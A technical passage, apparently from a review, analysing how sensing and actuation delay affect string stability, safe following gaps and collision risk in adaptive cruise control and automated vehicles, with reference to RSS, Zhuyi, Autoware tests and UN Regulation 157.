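With gains of 0.1 and 0.8, a headway of 1.2 seconds and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the left side is 2.06 and the right side is 2.92. The line is therefore unstable, even though the same settings are stable when all the data are equally late. The instability arises because the controller compares the ego vehicle's current speed with an old speed of the vehicle ahead. If both vehicles are braking at 2 m/s², the vehicle ahead appears 1 m/s faster than it is, so the ego vehicle brakes too little at first and has to brake harder later.

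Engineers can correct this by using the ego vehicle's speed from the same moment as the other data, or by raising k_v to about 1.5. With strong enough gains, the headway in this model only has to exceed L instead of 2L. But strong gains reduce the actuation delay the controller can tolerate, because the limit of 1/(2L) still applies to that part of the delay.

### Measurements of commercial cruise control

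Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car drove set speed profiles while the test car followed it using adaptive cruise control (ACC). The team then fitted their model's headway, gains and delay to each car's behaviour at its shortest and longest gap settings. All 14 fitted models were string unstable.

A test of one car model confirmed this. Seven identical cars using adaptive cruise control (ACC) followed a lead vehicle at 50 mph. When the lead vehicle slowed by 6 mph, each car slowed more than the one in front. The last car slowed by 25 mph and fell below the minimum speed for its ACC, so its driver had to take over. On average, the drop in speed grew by about 23% per car. A simulation with the fitted model predicted a smaller drop for the last car, so the model may underestimate the instability.

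The fitted delays ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds. The fitting procedure capped delays at 1 second, and several were close to that limit, so the longest delays are uncertain.

Delay is only part of the explanation. Without delay, the condition above becomes 2hk_v + h²k_p ≥ 2. For the 14 fitted results, the left side is between 0.30 and 0.89, so all of them would be string unstable even with instantaneous sensors. The table shows three examples.

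| Car and gap setting | Headway (s) | Fitted delay (s) | 2hk_v + h²k_p (must be at least 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size sedan, shortest | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Compact sedan, longest | 2.02 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Compact SUV, longest | 1.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The compact sedan's headway is more than 13 times its delay, well above the minimum of twice the delay, but its gains are too low for string stability at that headway. An earlier paper, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), shows the trade-off between gains and headway without delay. With both gains at 0.5, a line of cars is string unstable at a headway of 0.75 seconds and string stable at 3.2 seconds. Lower gains require an even longer headway.

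Korbmacher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review. They attribute the instability of commercial systems to manufacturers' preference for smooth, comfortable driving, which makes the cars slow to respond. In one experiment they describe, five cars from four manufacturers had response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. The doubling rule from Ma and colleagues doesn't apply directly to these figures, because a measured response time includes the car's gradual reaction as well as pure delay. Doubling them would give headways of 3.4 to 5 seconds, far beyond the 0.8 to 2.2 seconds recommended in the ACC standard ISO 15622.

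The review also covers tests on public roads. In one, seven cars with ACC and lane centring drove almost 500 km as a group. Groups of more than three or four cars became so unstable that the cars risked colliding when speeds fluctuated. In a comparison using four cars, the line was string unstable with ordinary ACC but became string stable when the cars had radio links.

### Collisions in a string-stable line

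Vehicles in a string-stable line can still collide. String stability means that small disturbances to steady driving don't grow from one vehicle to the next, but the first disturbance can already be large enough to close the gap. The analysis also assumes that a vehicle can brake as hard as the controller commands.

Suppose a car cuts in 15 m ahead of the ego vehicle from the first example, driving 5 m/s slower. The gap error is −20 m, so the controller commands 0.1 × (−20) + 0.8 × (−5) = −6 m/s². If the ACC can't brake that hard, the gap becomes smaller than the stability analysis predicts.

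Korbmacher and colleagues describe a stricter property, overdamped string stability, which guarantees that vehicles following one another in a lane won't collide. It requires disturbances to die away without oscillating. For the controller here, without delay, hk_v must be at least 1. In the string-stable example from Ma and colleagues, hk_v is only 0.96.

In *Safe and Stable Connected Cruise Control for Connected Automated Vehicles*, Chen, Orosz and Molnar (2024) simulate a car braking behind a vehicle that suddenly stops. With the same gains, the car keeps a safe distance if it responds instantly but not if its acceleration lags the command by 0.6 seconds. This is a gradual lag rather than a pure delay. Chen and colleagues also calculate a critical lag above which no choice of gains is safe. In most of the cases they study, string stability is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

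### When another vehicle cuts in

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios*, studied what delay does when a vehicle moves into the gap. They describe the ego vehicle's acceleration, a, with a delay equation:

T a′(t) + a(t) = k_s × gap error(t − L) + k_v × speed difference(t − L) + k_a × a(t − L)

T is the actuation lag, L is the sensing delay, which is the same for all measurements, a′ is the rate at which acceleration changes, and k_s, k_v and k_a are gains. For the first L seconds after a cut-in, the gap error and speed difference on the right-hand side still refer to the vehicle that was previously ahead. If that vehicle is pulling away, the ego vehicle accelerates towards the one that has just cut in.

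One study tested 334 sets of controller settings, based on data from commercial cars with adaptive cruise control, at sensing delays of up to 0.3 seconds. Without delay, all 334 were stable, meaning that a single car returned to its desired gap after a disturbance. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, 126 of them (38%) were unstable. One controller that the paper describes in detail was stable at 0.1 seconds but not at 0.2 seconds. The cars that supplied the data already had some sensing delay. If the settings were fitted without accounting for that delay separately, adding 0.3 seconds counts part of the delay twice and overstates the number of unstable controllers.

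In one simulated cut-in at 20 m/s, the smallest gap was 3.43 m without delay and 0.77 m with a 0.3-second delay. The starting positions listed in the paper would leave about 40 m between the two vehicles, which is hard to reconcile with such small gaps, so the difference between the runs is more informative than either gap.

Zhang and colleagues then calculated the risk of collision for 50 controllers that remained stable despite the delay. They assumed that the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can once it detects the cut-in, so every collision they count is one that its brakes could not have prevented. Without delay, there were no collisions. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the average collision probability across all the cut-ins was 10%, but it varied greatly:

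| Cut-in, relative to the ego vehicle | Collision probability with 0.3 s delay |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 m/s slower | 0% |
| 3 m/s slower, gap 3 m too short | 2% |
| 5 m/s slower, gap 5 m too short | 80% |

The vehicle that cut in also braked afterwards. In a separate comparison of severe cut-ins, the collision probability was 82% if the vehicle cutting in braked and 19% if it kept its speed.

Speed matters because starting to brake 0.3 seconds later shortens the gap by 0.3 m for every 1 m/s that the ego vehicle has to lose. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s and another vehicle cuts in at 15 m/s, then slows to 11 m/s. The ego vehicle has to lose 9 m/s, so the delay shortens the gap by 2.7 m, plus any further distance lost if the ego vehicle accelerates during the delay towards the vehicle it was following before.

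Predicting a cut-in can compensate for the sensing delay. If software anticipates a lane change by 0.6 seconds and the delay is 0.3 seconds, the ego vehicle starts to respond 0.3 seconds before the other vehicle enters the lane. In highly adverse cases, where the other vehicle was 5 m/s slower and the gap was 5 m too short, this reduced the risk of collision by 91%. Anticipating the lane change by 0.3 seconds, which matched the delay, reduced the risk by 80%. Some risk remained because the data on the preceding vehicle were still late.

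The study may overstate the benefit of anticipation. It assumes that the software predicts 99.7% of real cut-ins, a figure from another study, and ignores false alarms on the grounds that they don't increase the risk of collision. But unnecessary braking can endanger the vehicle behind, especially in a line that isn't string stable.

### Controlling the predicted state

Like a planner, a gap controller can account for commands that have not yet taken effect. A predictor-based controller predicts the speed and gap L seconds from now, then computes the next command for that state.

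Suppose the ego vehicle from the first example is travelling at 25 m/s, 33 m behind a vehicle at a steady 23 m/s. Its actuation delay is 0.5 seconds, and for the last 0.5 seconds its controller has commanded −2 m/s². An ordinary controller uses the current state and commands −1.8 m/s². The predictor calculates that in 0.5 seconds the ego vehicle will be travelling at 24 m/s with a gap of 32.25 m, and commands −0.96 m/s². The ordinary controller brakes almost twice as hard because it does not account for braking that has been commanded but has not yet taken effect.

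*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) tests a predictor in simulation with an actuation delay of 1.2 seconds. The ego vehicle approached a slower vehicle from behind, with acceleration and braking limited to 1.96 m/s². Without the predictor, the ego vehicle came closer than the safe distance and exceeded the braking limit, but with it, the vehicle's speed and gap matched those of a car without delay. *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (2022) reports the same difference with and without a predictor for a simulated truck with a delay of 0.5 seconds.

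When Kiss and colleagues gave the predictor a delay of 0.6 seconds instead of the true 1.2, the ego vehicle again came too close. Adding a safety margin that grows as the vehicle nears the minimum distance solved the problem in that test. The headway rule from Ma and colleagues requires only an upper limit for the delay, but it results in longer gaps.

*Safe Delay-Adaptive Control of Strict-Feedback Nonlinear Systems with Application in Vehicle Platooning* (2024) proposes a method for an unknown delay that lies between known limits. The controller issues only commands that are safe for any delay in that range until it identifies the true value.

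Tests on real vehicles are rare. *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons* (Samii, de Haan and Bekiaris-Liberis, 2025) reports a test with two small electric cars at a headway of 1 second. The leading car had an actuation delay of 0.15 seconds, and software increased the follower's delay to 0.3 seconds. The leader sent its commands to the follower by radio, so the follower's predictor could account for changes in the leader's speed before they happened. When the leader accelerated and braked at 1.5 m/s², the follower's speed showed essentially no overshoot.

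The cars were travelling at only about 3 m/s, and the headway was more than three times the follower's delay, so a well-tuned ordinary controller might also have been string stable. In a more demanding simulation in the same paper, one of the five vehicles had a delay of 0.6 seconds and a headway of 1 second, less than the 1.2 seconds that the rule for ordinary ACC requires, and the line was still string stable.

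Without a radio link, the predictor has to assume what the vehicle ahead will do during the delay. In *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, a predictor that assumed a constant speed kept a safe distance until the vehicle ahead started to slow down. Allowing for braking of up to 2.5 m/s² throughout the one-second delay made the controller safe again. The vehicle ahead braked at 2 m/s², so the ego vehicle kept slightly more distance than it needed.

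## Following distance and collision risk

Even in a string-stable line, a vehicle needs a large enough gap to avoid a collision when the one ahead brakes hard. The required gap depends on how far the following vehicle travels before it reacts and on how quickly each vehicle can stop.

### Stopping distance

A vehicle travelling at speed v covers a distance of vρ during its reaction time, ρ. If it then brakes at a constant rate b, it stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2b):

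stopping distance = vρ + v²/(2b)

At 25 m/s, a vehicle with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² travels 12.5 m before it starts braking and 52.1 m while braking, for a total stopping distance of 64.6 m. Each extra 100 ms of delay adds 2.5 m. Delay accounts for 19% of the stopping distance at this speed but 38% at 10 m/s, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance travelled during the delay grows in proportion to speed.

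If the obstacle is a vehicle that is also braking, it keeps moving forward while the ego vehicle stops. When both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel, so the gap only has to be vρ, or 12.5 m here. The time headway must therefore be at least the reaction time. String stability generally requires a longer headway.

### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gap

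A real vehicle may be accelerating when the one ahead brakes, and it may have weaker brakes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) allows for both in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at up to *b_f*, and that the ego vehicle accelerates at up to *a* during its reaction time and then brakes at *b* or harder.

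During the reaction time, the ego vehicle covers at most vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then needs (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop. The vehicle ahead, which starts at speed v_f, travels at least v_f²/(2b_f) before it stops. The minimum safe gap is the difference, or zero if the difference is negative:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

The formula compares only the stopping positions because RSS assumes that the ego vehicle brakes more gently than the vehicle ahead. After the moment their speeds are equal, the ego vehicle is faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

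Extra delay increases the required gap because the ego vehicle travels further before it brakes and then brakes from a higher speed. The gap grows at a rate of (v + aρ)(1 + a/b) metres per second of delay. With a speed v of 25 m/s, acceleration a of 2 m/s², braking b of 6 m/s² and a reaction time ρ of 0.5 seconds, the rate is 26 × 1.33 = 34.7 m per second, or about 3.5 m for each extra 100 ms.

| Reaction time (s) | Gap if the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s² (m) | Gap if it brakes at 8 m/s² (m) |
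|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.1 | 23.1 |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.7 | 24.0 | 37.0 |
| 1.0 | 34.7 | 47.7 |

Assuming that the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s² instead of 6 adds 13 m to the required gap, as much as about 375 ms of delay. Even with a short reaction time, a gap can therefore be unsafe if the assumed braking is too low. Assuming too much braking makes the gap longer than necessary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if b_f were infinite, the ego vehicle would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. In this example, it would keep a gap of 69 m at a reaction time of 0.5 seconds.

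When the gap becomes too short, RSS allows the ego vehicle to accelerate at up to a for ρ seconds, then requires it to brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the vehicle has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction, from each safe moment to the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. The guarantee holds only under the proof's assumptions, including that the ego vehicle reacts within ρ seconds.

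Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can also fail when the ego vehicle has the better brakes. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s when the one ahead brakes at 5 m/s², and the ego vehicle holds its speed for 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the ego vehicle would stop well short of where the other stops. But the gap shrinks by 0.63 m before the ego vehicle brakes, and by another 1.04 m before it slows to the speed of the vehicle ahead. If the gap was less than 1.67 m to begin with, they collide while both are moving. The paper adds a second calculation for such cases.

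They also list reasons why a vehicle may brake less well than expected, including worn or overheated brakes, cold tyres, slopes and bends. Road surface can matter even more. Snow can cut a tyre's grip by half or more (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *VLM-CASE*). If the ego vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s² while the vehicle ahead is on a cleared patch and brakes at 6 m/s², the required gap for a reaction time of 0.5 seconds grows from 17 m to 73 m, and it would be 52 m even with no delay.

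Yang and colleagues adapt the RSS limits to the road surface, weather and light, which a vision-language model classifies from a camera image every 2 seconds. A controller running 20 times a second uses the latest classification to set its limits, so braking doesn't have to wait for the slower model. However, a car at 25 m/s could travel 50 m or more onto a snowy stretch before its limits changed, unless the camera had captured the snow before the car reached it.

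### The same braking event with 200 ms more delay

Suppose the ego vehicle follows another vehicle with a 12.5 m gap. Both travel at 25 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². At time zero, the vehicle ahead starts to brake, and the ego vehicle keeps a constant speed until it reacts.

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the gap has shrunk by 0.75 m when the ego vehicle starts to brake, and the ego vehicle is 3 m/s faster than the vehicle ahead. Both then slow down at the same rate, so this difference stays the same until the vehicle ahead stops after 4.17 seconds, when the gap is 0.75 m. The ego vehicle needs exactly 0.75 m to stop from 3 m/s, so it stops just as it reaches the other vehicle's bumper.

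With a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, the gap has shrunk by 1.47 m when the ego vehicle starts to brake, and the ego vehicle is moving 4.2 m/s faster than the vehicle ahead. At that rate, the remaining 11.03 m closes in 2.63 seconds. The ego vehicle hits the vehicle ahead 3.33 seconds after the start, with the ego vehicle travelling at 9.2 m/s and the other at 5.0 m/s.

The same extra delay is more dangerous when the obstacle is stationary. If the obstacle is 64.6 m away, the ego vehicle just avoids a collision with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. With 0.7 seconds, it travels 5 m further before braking and has 47.1 m left to stop. It hits the obstacle at √(25² − 2 × 6 × 47.1) = 7.7 m/s, or 28 km/h.

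| Reaction time (s) | Closing speed with the braking vehicle (m/s) | Impact speed with the stationary obstacle (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No impact | No impact |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 12.2 |

If the vehicle ahead is still moving at impact, the closing speed is bρ, the speed it lost before the ego vehicle reacted. For the stationary obstacle, the impact speed is √(2bv × extra delay). Because of the square root, impact speed rises fastest at first, so 50 ms of extra delay leads to an impact at 3.9 m/s, half the speed for 200 ms. When the ego vehicle has barely enough room to stop, a delay too small to notice in ordinary driving can cause a collision.

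### Choosing a reaction time for the formula

Engineers have to measure ρ for the whole system. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) tested ROS 2 driving software by making an object suddenly appear in front of a simulated vehicle and timing its response. The value they used, the 99th percentile of 500 runs, was 0.319 seconds when the vehicle planned its own trajectory and 0.450 seconds when a server planned it over a radio link. With the acceleration and braking values from the table of RSS gaps, the extra 0.131 seconds adds 4.5 m to the required gap at 25 m/s.

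One autonomous vehicle uses a server for planning only while the gap is long enough for the server's slower response. If the gap is shorter than that but still long enough to switch back safely, the vehicle prepares its own planner while the server continues to plan. In eight drives on real roads, this avoided seven unnecessary switches.

The simulator supplied the detections, so the 0.319 seconds excludes the time for sensing and object detection. For the real vehicle, Dehler and colleagues used 0.789 seconds, including 0.3 seconds they added to make critical situations easier to create. The remaining 0.49 seconds is probably closer to the true reaction time.

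Using the 99th-percentile response time also means that one response in a hundred is slower than the formula assumes. Dehler and colleagues consider this acceptable because the software runs again about 0.1 seconds later and will very likely be fast enough that time. This is reasonable if slow cycles are isolated, but in the Pony.ai recordings described earlier, LiDAR perception was sometimes late for more than 100 scans in a row.

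Slow cycles are also likely when the gap is short, because close, dense obstacles slow perception. If an engineer measures ρ on an open road and uses it in heavy traffic, the calculated gap may be too short where there is least room for error.

A lost detection can also delay braking, as in the highway simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues described earlier. In stop-and-go traffic, losing the vehicle ahead caused fewer collisions than on the highway, but the ego vehicle came within 1 m of another vehicle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% under normal perception.

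### How many frames a second a situation needs

RSS calculates a gap from a reaction time. Zhuyi, a model from Harvard University and NVIDIA, does the reverse and calculates how much delay the current situation allows. Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022) designed it to set a minimum frame rate for each camera, so that a vehicle can give its computing power to the cameras that need it most.

Zhuyi calculates a tolerable processing latency for each nearby object. It first tests a latency of 1 second, assuming that the ego vehicle keeps its current acceleration during the reaction time and then brakes at 4.9 m/s² or more. If the ego vehicle cannot slow to 90% of the object's speed within 90% of the available distance, Zhuyi reduces the latency by 33 ms and tests again. The first latency that passes is the tolerable latency for that object.

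The object with the lowest tolerable latency determines the camera's frame rate:

frames per second = 1 / lowest tolerable latency

If the most urgent object in view allows 167 ms, the camera needs 6 frames a second.

The tolerable delay can fall quickly as speed rises. If a stationary obstacle is 30 m away, Zhuyi allows 27 m for stopping. At 12 m/s, the ego vehicle can take 1.03 seconds to react. At 15 m/s it has 0.27 seconds, and at 16 m/s only 0.055 seconds. Above 16.3 m/s, it can't stop within the 27 m however fast its computer is. Hsiao and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied both vehicles' speeds. Few combinations needed 15 or more frames a second, because no frame rate was enough in most of the difficult ones.

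Researchers tested Zhuyi with NVIDIA's driving software in nine simulated scenarios. They ran the software at fixed rates from 1 to 30 frames a second, ten times at each rate, and recorded the lowest rate that avoided collisions. The last column shows the range of Zhuyi's highest estimates across these rates.

| Scenario | Speed (mph) | Lowest rate without collisions (frames/s) | Zhuyi's estimate (frames/s) |
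|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-out | 20 | 2 | 4–7 |
| Fast cut-out | 40 | 6 | 6.5–11.7 |
| Cut-in | 70 | Under 1 | 3.9–7.3 |
| Close cut-in | 60 | 3 | 4.4–6.9 |
| Close cut-in on a bend | 40 | 3 | 4.6–7.1 |
| Following, 50 m gap | 70 | Under 1 | 2–8 |
| Activity in front and to the side, first version | 40 | Under 1 | 1 |
| Second version | 40 | Under 1 | 2–3.4 |
| Third version | 60 | Under 1 | 2–6.6 |

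In the cut-out scenarios, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary obstacle, while other cars block the lanes on both sides. In the car-following scenario, the car ahead suddenly brakes to a stop. The ego vehicle needs fewer frames in the car-following scenario than in the fast cut-out, even though it is driving much faster, because a 50 m gap at 70 mph gives it a headway of 1.6 seconds. If both cars brake equally hard, the ego vehicle can take up to 1.6 seconds to react without hitting the car ahead.

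Zhuyi's estimates were always above the lowest safe rate, and the three cameras studied never needed more than 36% of the frames they would process at 30 frames a second each. But ten runs are too few to show that a rate is safe. Even with a 25% chance of a collision on each run, all ten would be collision-free about 6% of the time.

Zhuyi's allowance for confirming an object also contains a questionable assumption. The reaction time in the model is:

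reaction time = l + K(l − l₀)

Here l is the latency under test, l₀ is the system's current latency, and K is the number of frames that perception needs to confirm an object, which Hsiao and colleagues set to 5. If l equals l₀, the confirmation term is zero, so the model assumes that perception confirms the object without additional frames.

Suppose the ego vehicle has to react within 0.6 seconds. If its camera runs at 30 frames a second, the formula gives a tolerable latency of 128 ms, or 7.8 frames a second. If the camera runs at 5 frames a second, the tolerable latency rises to 267 ms, or 3.8 frames a second. But at 5 frames a second, the fifth frame comes 0.8 seconds after the first, which is too late. The formula's delay term makes sense for a car that the tracker already follows, but it can greatly underestimate the delay for one that has just appeared.

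In a cut-out, the obstacle has just appeared. Hsiao and colleagues leave hidden and undetected objects to future work. This omission matters most if Zhuyi runs during a drive, because it then calculates the required frame rate from the objects the vehicle has detected, so an undetected pedestrian doesn't raise the rate.

Converting latency into a frame rate also assumes that a system that produces 6 results a second takes 167 ms to produce each one. The Sony Honda computer produces ten trajectories a second, but its average delay is 296 ms. In a situation that allows only 167 ms, it would pass a check of its output rate even though its average delay is too long.

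### Car following with three seconds of inference

In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated car whose detector normally took about 0.1 seconds per image. When this inference time rose to about 3.2 seconds, the car hit the vehicle ahead in all 40 car-following runs, compared with no collisions at normal inference times. In a separate test, the slow detector also caused the car to run a red light.

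In 40 seconds of driving, the detector produced about 12 results instead of 400. The software tried to compensate for the delay by moving each detected vehicle's estimated position forward at constant speed. But the delay was longer than the time controllers in such systems typically plan ahead, which is only about 2 seconds according to Chen and colleagues.

The detector's results were also wrong in the slow runs, so delay alone may not have caused all 40 collisions. The tests don't show how much delay the car could have tolerated, because none used a delay between about 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

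### Autoware's 8.5-second headway

A vehicle can tolerate a long delay if it keeps far enough back. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how Autoware follows another vehicle in simulation. The vehicle ahead started from rest, held a steady speed and then braked to a stop at between 0.3 and 7.0 m/s². Autoware had no collisions in 120 runs and always stopped at least 7.4 m behind the other vehicle.

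While the vehicle ahead held its speed, Autoware's shortest headway in each run was between 5.5 and 9.4 seconds, with a median of 8.5. Liu and colleagues give an average headway of 1.42 seconds for human drivers on highways and classify any headway above 3 seconds as ultra-conservative.

The gap to the stopped vehicle was at least 17.3 m in every run when Autoware began to brake. Its top speed in these tests was 8.3 m/s, and a car braking at 6 m/s² from that speed needs 5.7 m to stop. Even in the run with the smallest gap, Autoware could therefore have started to brake 1.4 seconds later and still have stopped in time. With the median gap of 41.1 m, it could have started 4.3 seconds later than it did.

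The tests did not check this tolerance to delay, because Liu and colleagues bypassed perception and gave Autoware the true positions of all objects. In their cut-in tests, Autoware began to brake within 0.1 seconds in every run, faster than a vehicle could with the perception latencies measured earlier. The lack of collisions therefore shows that Autoware keeps a long gap, and the tolerance is calculated from that gap.

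A long gap ahead also doesn't protect against someone who enters it from the side. In the same assessment, Autoware hit pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk in 78.8% of runs, even though it had their exact positions.

Long gaps also reduce the number of vehicles a road can carry. If each vehicle is 5 m long, a lane moving at v m/s carries v/(gap + 5) vehicles per second. At 8.3 m/s, that is about 1,780 vehicles an hour with a headway of 1.42 seconds, but only about 400 with 8.5 seconds. Smaller delays also reduce capacity. At 25 m/s, using the RSS gap for a lead vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s², raising the reaction time from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds cuts the theoretical capacity by 17%, from about 2,570 to 2,140 vehicles an hour.

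Automated vehicles on real roads typically keep different headways from Autoware's. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted a car-following model to recorded trajectories of automated and human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles kept longer headways than human drivers at low speeds and shorter ones at medium and high speeds. In the study's simulations, these headways reduced traffic flow at low speeds and increased it at higher speeds.

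Other drivers can also shorten a vehicle's following distance by cutting in. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's autonomous cars with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. Drivers left a median gap of 7.58 m in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 m in front of the others. The difference remained among cut-ins at similar speeds, although gaps below 5 m were less common in front of the Waymo cars.

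The median speed of the vehicles cutting in front of Waymo cars was 51.7 km/h, or 14.4 m/s. If both vehicles travel at that speed and brake equally hard, a gap of 7.58 m gives the following vehicle 0.53 seconds to react. A vehicle that relied on an 8.5-second headway to make up for slow perception would lose most of its tolerance for delay as soon as another vehicle cut in.

If another driver cut in front of an automated vehicle, the vehicle would have to drop back, which slows the traffic behind. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models human drivers who cut in front of automated vehicles when there is a 12 m gap but need 23 m in front of other human drivers. In the model, with equal numbers of automated and human-driven vehicles, these cut-ins reduced the road's capacity from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles an hour. Capacity rose above its original level only when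 more than 85% of vehicles were automated.

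## What safety rules and crash records say about delay

Regulators usually require a vehicle to avoid certain collisions and leave its engineers to work out how fast it has to respond, rather than setting a maximum reaction time. Some rules also contain distances or times that imply an allowance for delay.

### Time allowances in UN Regulation 157

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes technical rules that many countries use to approve new vehicles. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a vehicle in its lane at up to 130 km/h without driver input. The regulation allows these systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic.

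At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must keep a minimum time headway. For cars and vans, it rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. For buses and heavier trucks, it rises from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds. Above 60 km/h, national rules on following distance apply.

The vehicle must also avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. The regulation gives no reaction time for this case, but one can be calculated from the minimum gap, which is 26.7 m at 60 km/h. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 17.4 m, and an ego vehicle braking at 6 m/s² needs 23.1 m. The ego vehicle can therefore travel about 21 m before it starts braking, which takes about 1.25 seconds. The slowest response in TIER IV's Autoware report, 667 ms before actuation, would be within that time.

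String stability allows less delay. By the doubling rule from Ma and colleagues, a headway of 1.6 seconds is enough for total delays below 0.8 seconds, and a headway of 1.0 second is enough for delays below 0.5 seconds. Regulation 157 requires the vehicle to restore its gap after a disturbance without harsh braking, using strategies that address "significant string instability", but it doesn't define "significant".

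The cut-in rule comes closest to a direct limit on reaction time. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than:

v_rel / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v_rel is the difference in speed in m/s, and the result is in seconds. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by v_rel × 0.35 + v_rel²/(2 × 6) before the speeds match. Dividing this distance by v_rel gives the time to collision in the formula.

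If the ego vehicle is going 60 km/h and the other vehicle 40 km/h, the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 m. Brakes also need time to reach full force. If the force builds evenly over 0.4 seconds, the build-up uses about 0.2 of the 0.35 seconds and leaves 0.15 seconds for sensing, computing and sending the command. The Sony Honda computer takes about twice that long just to get from camera exposure to a trajectory.

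The system has more than 0.35 seconds to respond, because that period starts only when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. A system that responds to the sideways movement therefore has at least 1.07 seconds, while one that waits for the vehicle to enter the lane would probably respond too late.

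The rule also assumes that the vehicle cutting in keeps its speed. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, severe cut-ins caused far more collisions when that vehicle braked. The regulation still requires the system to minimize risk in such cases but accepts that it may not always avoid a collision.

### How far ahead the sensors must detect

Regulation 157 also sets a minimum forward detection range for each maximum speed, assuming braking at 5 m/s². The range minus the braking distance determines how much time the vehicle has before it must brake for a stationary obstacle.

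| Maximum speed (km/h) | Minimum detection range (m) | Braking distance at 5 m/s² (m) | Time left before braking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 27.8 | 1.09 |
| 80 | 60 | 49.4 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 90 | 77.2 | 0.46 |
| 130 | 150 | 130.4 | 0.54 |

The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognize a target and generate a control signal. If the vehicle must still be that far from the target when it generates the signal, a slower system needs longer-range sensors. At 130 km/h, a vehicle travels 10.8 m in 300 ms, so a system with that delay would have to capture a stationary car in a frame at about 161 m to generate a control signal at 150 m. All the time in the last column would then be available for the brakes.

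The regulation's explicit reaction times for lane changes apply to the driver approaching from behind, not to the automated vehicle. The automated vehicle must not force that driver to brake harder than 3 m/s². The calculation assumes that the driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the automated vehicle begins to cross the marking, or 1.4 seconds after if the system has not detected the approaching vehicle for at least one second while the automated vehicle was moving sideways. The distance between the two vehicles must never be less than the automated vehicle travels in one second.

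Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h and the other vehicle at 130 km/h. The required distance is 43 m with the shorter reaction time and 51 m with the longer one. If the automated vehicle's data are 300 ms old and it doesn't correct for the delay, the other vehicle is 2.5 m closer than it appears.

### Emergency braking rules

Emergency braking rules for ordinary cars specify what the system must achieve. According to UNECE, UN Regulation No. 152 requires a system that detects a possible forward collision, warns the driver and brakes to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The US equivalent is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) document *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires the system to detect and react to an imminent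 crash with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian. In November 2024, NHTSA corrected the test in which an obstruction hides a crossing pedestrian, and NHTSA (2025) delayed the effective date of the amendments to March 20, 2025.

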